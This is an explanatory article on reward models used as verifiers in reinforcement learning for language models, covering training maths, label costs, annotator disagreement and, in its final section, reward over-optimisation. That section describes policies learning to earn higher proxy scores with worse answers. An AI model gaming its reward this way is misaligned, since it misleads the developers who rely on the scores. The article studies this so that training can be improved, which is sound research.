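# Reward models as verifiers in reinforcement learning: what they cost, how they are gamed and where they fail

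## What a reward model is and how it serves as a verifier

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. It is trained on judgements made by humans or another model, and then scores answers in their place. Its main use is in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model, called the policy, produces answers and learns from the scores they earn. The verifier is whatever decides how much reward an answer earns. It can be a trained network or an ordinary program, such as one that compares a final number with the known solution. Researchers use the term "reward model" loosely, and *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the area, counts programs as reward models too. Keeping the term for trained networks makes it easier to ask when a network can replace a program as the verifier and what happens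 when it scores answers badly.

### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat. The thermostat reads the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it switches at random. Over many rounds, it repeats the choices that led to reward more often, until it turns the heater on when the room is cold and keeps it off when the room is warm.

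With a language model, the prompt takes the place of the room temperature and a whole answer takes the place of the switch. One round goes like this:

1. The policy samples several answers to each prompt in a batch. Sampling means drawing each token (a word or a piece of one) at random according to the policy's own probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. The verifier scores every answer.
3. An update shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

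A thermometer can measure a thermostat's reward, but no instrument can score an essay or a proof, and people are far too slow to grade as many answers as training requires. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first of the reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each step covered 32 questions with 16 answers each. Over 10,400 steps, that made about 5.3 million answers to grade. Each update also depends only on the score, so a mistake that the verifier makes consistently becomes, in effect, part of the task.

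### From comparisons to a score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported that in some domains people find it easier to pick the better of two things than to score either one. Reward models are therefore usually trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. To build the reward model, the researchers took a language model already trained on example answers. They removed its last layer, which normally turns the internal state into probabilities for the next token, and trained the rest to output a single number. Labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

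To get from pairs to scores, the recipe uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If two answers have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Chess ratings work the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other. Training then adjusts the network to make the labels it has seen as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss $-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)$, with $r_c$ the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ that of the rejected one.

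Suppose the network scores two answers 1.2 and 0.2. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller will prefer the first. The loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, if the label agrees, and $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31, if it doesn't. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.27 in the first case, where training widens the gap, and 0.73 in the second, where training narrows it. The unexpected label therefore affects the network almost three times as strongly as the expected one.

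That has both benefits and drawbacks, because the labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some labellers' choices predicted those labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and other labellers' choices with 69.6%. Christiano and colleagues dealt with the noise by assuming that the human answers at random one time in ten. The loss on a mislabelled pair would otherwise grow without limit as the gap in reward widened, but under this assumption no predicted probability falls below 0.05, so the loss is at most about 3.0.

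The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 fit the labels exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.2, so a reward model of this kind has no natural zero and no pass mark. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by shifting all scores so that the answers their labellers had written scored 0 on average.

### Preferred and correct

A preference label records which of two answers was preferred, so it depends on what an answer is compared with, while the answer's correctness does not. One answer is still labelled as better when both are wrong, and when both are right the label reflects some other difference, perhaps that one was better laid out.

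A network can learn correctness directly from single answers labeled right or wrong. It outputs a probability between 0 and 1 and is trained with the standard loss for a binary classifier. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares this loss with the Bradley-Terry loss used to train preference models, and points out that the Bradley-Terry loss constrains only relative differences between scores. A score of 0.9 from the classifier therefore estimates how likely one answer is to be correct, while the same score from a preference model has no meaning until it is compared with another score.

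Preference scores end up serving as a test of correctness for three reasons. People tend to prefer the correct answer when they can tell which it is. Most requests also have no answer key. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues drew from OpenAI's customers, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. Finally, the training algorithm accepts any number as a reward. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces this last point to control theory, where the methods were developed for objectives with a definite optimum, such as minimising energy use. A model of what crowdworkers like has no such optimum, but the algorithm still treats a higher score as better behaviour.

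InstructGPT's reward model was trained on preferences that did not put correctness first. Workers prioritised helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, a mismatch OpenAI's researchers acknowledged. The training still worked fairly well. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, the model it was trained from. Preference is therefore a usable stand-in for correctness, at least for a policy that has had a moderate amount of training against it.

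### Kinds of verifier and kinds of error

Five sorts of verifier do most of the work in current training:

- A rule-based checker is a program. It compares the final answer with a reference answer (the known correct one), or runs code against tests.
- A discriminative model is a network that outputs a score or verdict directly, without writing anything first. The Bradley-Terry model above is one, and so is the right-or-wrong classifier.
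- A generative judge is a language model that writes out an assessment and then gives its verdict. It can work with or without a reference answer, and on one answer or several at once.
- A process reward model scores each step of a solution. An outcome reward model scores the solution as a whole.
- A rubric judge is a language model that goes through a list of weighted criteria, written for that one prompt, and marks each as met or not met. The weighted total becomes the reward.

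The categories overlap. A process reward model can be discriminative or generative, and a rubric judge is a generative judge with a checklist.

A verifier that marks answers right or wrong can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong answer that earns reward, such as a faulty program that passes a thin set of tests. A false negative is a right answer that earns none. Rule-based checkers are prone to false negatives because they can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. *Tulu 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) reports that letting the grading script look for the final answer in three ways instead of one sometimes raised scores on a mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points, with no change to the models. A preference model doesn't mark answers right or wrong, so the two terms don't strictly apply to it. Its corresponding failure is to rank a wrong answer above a right one.

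### What training does with the score

The simplest way to use a reward model's score is best-of-n, which works without training the policy. The policy samples n answers to each question, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Each question therefore takes n answers' worth of compute.

Reinforcement learning does change the parameters, and developers usually want to know how far the policy has travelled. The standard measure is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which for a policy $\pi$ and a starting model $\pi_0$ is

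$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is the average, over answers $y$ that the trained policy gives to a prompt $x$, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become since the start of training. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An answer whose probability has doubled contributes 0.69 nats, and an unchanged policy has a divergence of 0. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this log-ratio from the reward to penalize departures from the starting model. The penalty was useful because most of their preference pairs came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so the reward model was trained on few answers like those a heavily trained policy might write.

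The update itself needs a sense of what to expect. A score of 0.8 is good news on a hard problem and bad news on an easy one. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, did away with it. In its method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, the policy answers each prompt several times and the group's own average serves as the expectation. The advantage of answer $i$, which sets how hard the update pushes its tokens up or down, is

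$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Take a group of four answers to an arithmetic problem, one right and three wrong, with a checker that pays 1 or 0. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. (Some code divides by n − 1 when it computes the standard deviation, which gives 1.5 and −0.5.)

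If the checker mistakenly passes one of the wrong answers, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages are 1, 1, −1, −1. The wrong answer's advantage rises from −0.58 to 1, and the right answer's advantage falls because it is no longer the only one rewarded. If the checker instead rejects the one right answer, all four rewards and advantages are 0, and the model learns nothing from the group.

A preference model behaves differently when all four answers are wrong. Suppose it scores them 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Two wrong answers become more likely, whereas an accurate checker would have left the policy unchanged. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scores ten times closer together would produce the same advantages, so even a faint and possibly meaningless preference affects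 training as much as a strong one. *DeepSeekMath* presents the fit between GRPO and reward models as a strength, since both work by comparing answers to the same question. That seems right for matters of taste, but for matters of fact it means that the least bad mistake is rewarded.

### A short history

Modern work on reward models began in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had people compare video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward formula. Over the next five years, researchers extended the method to language models, first for summaries and then, with InstructGPT and ChatGPT, for requests of every kind. A second line of work began in 2021 with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, in which Cobbe,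 Kosaraju and colleagues trained networks to judge whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct, and used them to choose among sampled solutions.

Programs then replaced learned reward models, at least for reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* had still scored answers with a learned reward model. In November 2024 *Tulu 3* instead used a checking function that gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and gave the approach its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Tulu 3* also tried adding a reward model's scores to the checker's and found that this mostly added noise. Two months later *DeepSeek-R1* used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic on a much larger scale, while keeping reward models for helpfulness and safety.

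Researchers have since returned to learned verifiers for problems that rule-based programs cannot check. In *RLLM*, a paper from Meta, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained a small policy of 1.7 billion parameters with either a rule-based checker or a 32-billion-parameter generative judge, both of which had the reference answers. When the training problems suited the checker, the judge gave little advantage, and the resulting policies averaged 40.9% and 39.6% on five mathematics benchmarks. When the answers were hard to check, the policy trained with the judge reached 43.2% and the one trained with the checker 35.7%. The second comparison somewhat favors the judge, because the researchers defined a hard problem as one whose final answer a rule-based program could not validate. Still, those are the problems for which one would want a judge. The judge also had to be trained, on 18,774 examples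 that a still larger model had marked right or wrong.

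## What the labels cost

Labels from a larger model, which Meta used for its judge, cost less than labels from people. Human annotators charge from ten cents to several dollars to compare two answers, and specialists charge far more. A team that trains a reward model also pays for prompts and answers, for repeat labels to check whether annotators agree, and for new labels once training has changed the policy.

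### Prompts and answers

Prompts are often free because a company can take them from its users' requests, and a language model can write an answer for a fraction of a cent. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) paid $0.0023, at February 2025 prices, for each answer OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote to a school mathematics problem. They cite an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for an answer written by a person.

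*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' handbook, recommends 50,000 to 100,000 prompts with four to eight answers each, generated by several models at different levels of randomness. Variety matters because neither annotators nor the reward model learns anything from a choice between two near-copies. At the GPT-4o price, the 200,000 to 800,000 answers would cost between $460 and $1,840.

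Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already learned from example answers, so one budget has to cover both examples and comparisons. Raghavendra and colleagues trained models of under 10 billion parameters on up to 20,000 items and varied the split. Below 1,000 items, the models did best when trained only on examples. Above that, the best share of comparisons grew with the number of items. On three of four tasks, 5,000 items, a quarter of them examples, worked about as well as 20,000 items, three-quarters of them examples. Models trained without examples did badly, especially in mathematics, where the base model often gave a bare answer and comparisons alone didn't teach it to show its working in the expected format.

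### The price of a human comparison

Most of the price comes down to pay and speed. If *w* is the hourly rate, *t* the minutes per judgement, *k* the number of people who judge each pair and *f* the share of pairs that survive quality checks, then one usable pair costs

$$c = \frac{w \, t \, k}{60 \, f}.$$

A label that takes one person three minutes at $50 an hour costs $2.50, if every label is usable. The hourly rate is realistic, since *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, the front page of the job board AITraining.jobs, gave $50 as the median advertised rate on 5 December 2026 and $35 to $150 as the typical range. Those are offers to workers, and a laboratory that hires through a platform also pays the platform's margin. As a rule of thumb, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests $2 to $5 per comparison with three annotators per pair, which is in a similar range.

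Simpler labels cost much less. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers paid people on the crowdwork site Prolific £9 an hour to mark TikTok comments for hate speech. The 5,000 labels cost $416, or $0.083 each, including the platform's fee, which made up a quarter of the total. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about $0.001 each. A short comment takes seconds to read, while comparing two long answers can mean checking facts in both.

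*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) contains the first widely cited price comparison for preference labels, which dates from 2023. Using list prices, it estimates $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for one from a language model, as used in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The human figure is based on Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged about $0.11 per 50 words, and on an average of 304 words for a Reddit post with two candidate summaries. The model figure assumes GPT-4's rates, with 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens per run. Each comparison was run twice with the answers swapped, because models tend to favour answers in a certain position. The estimates leave out the cost of training annotators and setting up the labelling model.

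A year later, *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues at Tencent, 2024) reported a much wider gap between the costs of human and AI labels. It collected nine answers per prompt, which makes 36 pairs. Labelling them all with GPT-3.5 cost ¥0.32 per prompt. Having three people label each pair cost ¥6.3 per pair. The paper puts the human total at about ¥150 per prompt, but 36 times ¥6.3 is ¥227. On either figure, human labels cost hundreds of times as much as GPT-3.5's.

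The cheap labels were often wrong, though, and a price per label is of little use without an accuracy figure. In samples checked by people, GPT-3.5's preferences were right 58.6% of the time overall and 48.1% of the time on multiple-choice questions, which is about chance. After the policy was trained on these labels, its answers won more head-to-head comparisons judged by human raters, but the share of answers that raters found satisfactory fell by 4.58%. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 check final answers against the known solutions before comparing anything else, which added only ¥0.03 per prompt. Label accuracy rose to 80% on mathematics and 82.2% on multiple-choice questions, and satisfaction ended 2.08% above its starting level.

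Labels generated by models have kept getting cheaper. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0011 per GPT-4o preference label in early 2025, about a fiftieth of the 2023 estimate, though for a different task.

### How Skywork divided the work

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of a real labelling effort. The team, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and had people work out which of the existing labels to trust. Fewer than 20 annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, and together they produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. The estimated cost was $0.10 to $0.70 a pair. Some of the researchers labelled without pay, so a company that copied the project would probably pay more.

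Thirty-nine weeks at that pace comes to between 78,000 and 117,000 labels, and so to a total of somewhere between $8,000 and $82,000. That is a small sum for the reward models that came out of it, and the reason is the way the team divided the work between people and models. One round went like this:

1. People label a set of "gold" pairs. They may use search engines and language models, and must look up factual claims, but the final decision is theirs.
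2. The team trains a reward model on "silver" pairs, which language models have labelled, and tests it on the gold pairs.
3. Wherever the reward model ranks a gold pair wrongly or hesitates, a program fetches similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It fetches up to eight after an error. After a correct prediction made with probability *p*, it fetches 8(1 − *p*), rounded up, which is four at 60% confidence and one at 90%.
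4. Several language models label the fetched pairs by vote. Their instructions include the most similar gold pairs as worked examples.

Eight rounds produced about a million pairs, and people did no more labelling after that. The team trained a second reward model on the gold pairs alone and used it to filter the remaining tens of millions. It kept a pair if the original label agreed with this gold model and with either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the earlier rounds. This left about 26 million pairs.

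In an early version of the data, with 16 million pairs, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 290,000 curated pairs (1.8% of the pool). Its average score on six benchmarks beat that of the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Models had labelled most of the curated pairs, so the result doesn't show what 290,000 human labels would do. Uncurated data was of little use, since adding 12 million uncurated pairs left the reward model no better than the one the team had started with.

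The human share of the work seems to have mattered most. In a test of a single round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be noise, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Liu and colleagues also varied what the annotators had to work with:

| What annotators could use | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
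| Also notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and language models, under the full protocol | 3.2 |

By this measure, careful labels were worth about eight times as much as quick ones. After eight rounds, the reward model with human guidance scored 83.0, and a version that used only language models and the reward model scored 74.5.

The paper ends by suggesting how to divide $50,000 among 50,000 gold pairs, 500,000 silver pairs and several million pairs that only go through the filter. It assumes that a gold label costs $0.50, a silver label $0.05 and a filtered pair $0.01. At those prices, the gold and silver pairs already use up the $50,000, and each million filtered pairs would add another $10,000.

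### A thousand dollars of each

Skywork used human and model labels together. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, November 2026) compares the value each provides for the same budget.

The synthetic pairs cost $0.0102 each for general helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries. An 8-billion-parameter model invents a conversation in the voice of a randomly chosen persona and writes two candidate replies. A 32-billion-parameter judge compares the replies 32 times, with their order randomized, and the majority verdict becomes the label. Nearly all of the money went on judging, which took $1,052.67 of the $1,068.23 spent on helpfulness. By my estimate from these figures, a single vote per pair would have cut the cost to about 0.05 cents, and it would have matched the majority 92% of the time.

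The researchers inferred the human price from an earlier project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a language model into harmful answers. That project reported labour costs of at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 conversations, or about $1.30 to $1.55 each, and the researchers used the low end. At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones (about 52,000 for summaries).

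Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) with budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000. For human data they added a $13,000 budget, which buys 10,000 pairs. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a reward model. The win rate is the share of 2,048 test prompts on which an AI judge chose the trained model's answer over the preferred answer in the test set.

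On helpfulness, synthetic data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars. Two of the models then levelled off, while Olmo's win rate fell from 0.876 to 0.794 at the $1,000 tier and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The plateau probably occurred because every pair came from one small generator and one judge, so further pairs added little new information. Human pairs from HelpSteer3, a public dataset with instructed annotators, had little effect at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000 they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

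On summaries, human data never caught up. Llama reached 0.59 with $13,000 of human pairs and 0.72 with synthetic ones. Qwen could already summarise tolerably before training, and small amounts of human data made it worse:

| Spent on human pairs | Number of pairs | Qwen's win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| $300 | 230 | 0.20 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 0.28 |
| $3,900 | 3,000 | 0.31 |
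| $7,800 | 6,000 | 0.42 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | 0.52 |
| $15,600 | 12,000 | 0.53 |

Buying a mix of human and synthetic labels didn't help either. Synthetic pairs are so much cheaper that spending 90% of the money on human pairs still yields about 14 synthetic pairs for every human one. The researchers therefore tested mixtures with 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget spent on human pairs. Llama's summaries scored between 0.52 and 0.56, below what either source achieved alone, and no mixture's average clearly beat the better single source. Lee and colleagues had also found no gain from training one reward model on both kinds of label. Skywork's success with both doesn't contradict this, because Skywork used human labels to guide the models' labelling and filtering, not just as additional training data.

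Paying for human data also doesn't guarantee quality. All three models performed worse after training on pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments. Lee and colleagues had also found no meaningful improvement from that dataset.

Because DPO skips the reward model, these results can't show how reliable one would remain as a policy trains against it. Lee and colleagues trained separate reward models on human and AI labels. Those trained on human labels predicted held-out human preferences more accurately, at 79.3% versus 74.2% on summaries and 76.0% versus 67.8% on helpfulness. Yet human raters liked the resulting policies about equally. Against a baseline without reinforcement learning, the policy from AI labels won 71% of summary comparisons and the one from human labels won 73%. This supports using cheap AI labels, at least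 for the modest models of the time.

A second worry is that the AI judge used for scoring may share the preferences of the AI judge that labelled the synthetic data. Two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task themselves and agreed with the scoring judge 66% to 78% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring, but the sample is small.

The price of human labels matters more. Banerjee and colleagues checked that their conclusions hold for prices between $1.00 and $1.60 a pair, but Skywork paid $0.10 to $0.70. At $0.10, the 10,000 human pairs that won on helpfulness for two of the three models would have cost $1,000 instead of $13,000, and human data would have won at equal cost. At $2.50, they would have cost $25,000. So the finding that synthetic data wins at any matched budget depends on what a team pays its annotators.

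### When annotators disagree

OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT agreed 72.6% of the time, and most later figures are within about ten points of that. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, reports nearly 80% on 300 pairs. The two researchers who checked the judge in *Human or Synthetic?* agreed on 80% of helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of summaries. Since two people who guess at random agree half the time, researchers often quote Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for those two researchers was 0.58 on helpfulness and 0.21 on summaries.

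People don't fully agree with themselves either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called that answer "much better", and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then tested models only on the "much better" pairs. They had also discarded 151 of 972 judgements (15.5%) for failed attention checks and similar problems, and discarded labels usually cost as much as good ones.

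A team can deal with disagreement by dropping disputed pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises discarding any pair with less than 70% agreement, and with three annotators that is stricter than it sounds. Two out of three is 67%, so only unanimous pairs survive. If any two annotators agree with probability *a*, the share of unanimous pairs is

$$u = \frac{3a-1}{2},$$

because in a split vote exactly one of the three pairs of annotators agrees. At 72.6% agreement, 59% of pairs survive. Three people on $50 an hour, at three minutes each, then cost about $12.70 per usable pair, five times the price of a single opinion.

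Majority voting keeps every pair. If each pair has a right answer and annotators err independently, agreement of 72.6% implies that each annotator is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of three about 93%. But the assumption that each pair has a right answer is doubtful. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that some disagreement reflects legitimate differences in interpretation or values, and cites evidence that majority votes can under-represent some social groups. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels express no preference at all, because the annotator had none before being asked. Paying for more votes on such a pair would not settle which response is better.

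Labels can also record how the annotators split. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses "soft" labels, so a two-to-one vote becomes a target probability of 0.67. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss is then lowest when the two scores differ by log 2, or about 0.69. A majority label would set the target to 1, and training would keep pushing the scores apart.

Language models seem to agree with one another more often than people do. *TaP* found that AI annotators agreed more than 90% of the time. But models can share a bias, so they can agree and still be wrong. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers in a comparison, the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 still favoured the same position 56% of the time.

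### Specialists, rubrics and step labels

As models improve, fewer people can tell which of two answers is better, and those who can are expensive. On 4 December 2026, advertised rates for experts in law, medicine and finance in roles open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. In October, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported offers of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. A five-minute comparison costs $2 at the lowest of these rates and $33 at the highest.

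Much expert work now goes into rubrics instead of comparisons. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes a project at Mercor, which sells training data. Several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria for judging other answers. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. One of the writers found Mercor through an advertisement that promised $45 an hour or more. At $45 to $150 an hour, three hours of work comes to $135 to $450 per rubric, before the review.

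A rubric costs 54 to 180 times as much as an ordinary comparison at $2.50, but it can be used to grade every later answer to its prompt, while a preference label covers only two answers. If a $135 rubric is used for 1,000 answers, it costs 13.5 cents per answer, plus the judge's fee. Whether the money is well spent depends on how good the criteria are.

Labels for single steps of a solution are also expensive because so many are needed. PRM800K, the best-known human-labeled set, which OpenAI released in 2023, has about 800,000 step labels on some 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. If annotators earned $50 an hour and took five minutes per solution, a set of that size would cost about $312,500 today, or 39 cents per step. Such costs are one reason researchers are interested in labeling steps automatically.

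### Labels go out of date

A reward model usually learns from answers that an early version of the policy wrote. As training changes the policy, its answers look less and less like the ones the annotators saw. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale", and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends collecting data repeatedly to correct this. The textbook also warns that annotators' standards drift, and suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits, which require more labels.

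A refresh can reuse the old prompts, but the policy has to answer them again and someone has to label the new pairs. Labeling 2,500 pairs costs $6,250 at $2.50 a pair and takes about a week at Skywork's pace, and the training run may have to wait. A model can label the same pairs for $25, at a cent a pair. Model labels are therefore especially attractive for refreshes, even if a team wants human labels at the start.

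Lee and colleagues also tried replacing preference labels with a language model that scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training, so there was no reward model to become outdated. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model was trained on labels from a language model of the same size. With this method, the cost shifts from collecting labels to running the scoring model. Training DeepSeek's R1-Zero required about 5.3 million grades. If each cost as much as a GPT-4o preference label in 2025, the total would be about $5,800.

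### A worked budget

Take a small company that wants a reward model for an assistant that answers general questions. It draws its prompts from its own users and makes the following assumptions:

- Annotators earn $50 an hour, take three minutes per judgement and work through a platform that adds a third to their pay, as Prolific did in the hate-speech project.
- People label 10,000 pairs at the start, and two more people judge 1,000 of those pairs to measure agreement.
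- The company refreshes the data twice, with 2,500 new human pairs each time.
- It discards 15% of all human judgements and buys replacements.
- A model labels another 75,000 pairs over the whole project, at $0.01 each.
- Every pair needs two new answers, at $0.0023 each.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | 180,000 | $414 |
| Human labels at the start | 10,000 | $25,000 |
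| Repeat judgements to measure agreement | 2,000 | $5,000 |
| Human labels for two refreshes | 5,000 | $12,500 |
| Replacements for discarded judgements | 3,000 | $7,500 |
| Platform fee | one third of pay | $16,667 |
| Model labels | 75,000 | $750 |
| **Total** | | **$67,831** |

The 20,000 human judgements take 1,000 hours and make up 98% of the bill, which excludes engineers' time and the computing needed to train the reward model. With lawyers on $400 an hour, the total would be about $534,000. At an all-in price of $0.50 per judgement, which is within Skywork's range, the total would be about $11,200. If a model labelled all 90,000 pairs, the company would pay about $1,300.

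The company could also save about $44,000 by having annotators spend one minute on each judgement instead of three. But Skywork's annotators needed time to look things up. When they judged from the conversation and the two answers alone, most of the benefit of their work disappeared.

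## When a higher reward score means worse answers

A reward model will overrate some answers, however carefully people label the data. This does little harm at first, because good answers score well too. But the harder training pushes a policy towards high scores, the more often the policy gives overrated answers instead of good ones. Eventually the answers get worse while the score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation.

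In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that giving their 6-billion-parameter verifier more solutions to choose from improved accuracy on school mathematics problems, but only up to about 400 solutions per problem. Beyond that, accuracy fell. They attributed the drop to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which a big enough batch will contain. They settled on 100 solutions per problem, which gave most of the benefit with a quarter of the compute.

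Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer also improved results. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200. Voting probably helps because a single wrong solution that the verifier scores too highly no longer decides the answer by itself.

### A network in place of people

Cobbe and colleagues could see the decline because every problem had an answer key. Without a key, somebody has to judge the policy's answers at many stages of optimisation, and the differences between stages are small enough to need a great many judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by letting a large reward model stand in for people. Its score, the gold reward, counts as the truth by definition. The experiment went like this:

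1. A policy wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, marked whichever answer it scored higher as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers set aside 10,000 for testing.
2. Proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from the other 90,000.
3. The researchers optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and the gold model scored the results.

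The proxy's score is the proxy reward, and in an ordinary project it would be the only score anyone sees.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 samples, but among 100 samples it scored a sentence about a tornado highest. The proxy score of the top answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while its gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results on single prompts are erratic, but the average gold reward over many prompts rose smoothly and then declined as the number of samples grew.

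Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the averages. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. (The square root is convenient because KL behaves like a squared distance.) The gain in gold reward over the starting policy is then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast the answers improve early on, and $b$ sets how quickly the improvement wears off. Both differ between the two methods and between reward models. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

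For best-of-n, no one has to measure the KL divergence, since it follows from the number of samples:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Cobbe and colleagues' 400 solutions come to 5.0 nats. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to data they already had.

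### Finding the peak

The best-of-n formula is a parabola in $d$. The gain is largest at $d = a/2b$, where it equals $a^2/4b$, and it is gone at $d = a/b$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, the peak is at $d = 1.67$, or 2.8 nats, which takes about 43 samples. At $d = 3.33$ the chosen answers are no better than a single random sample:

| Samples per prompt | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
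| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
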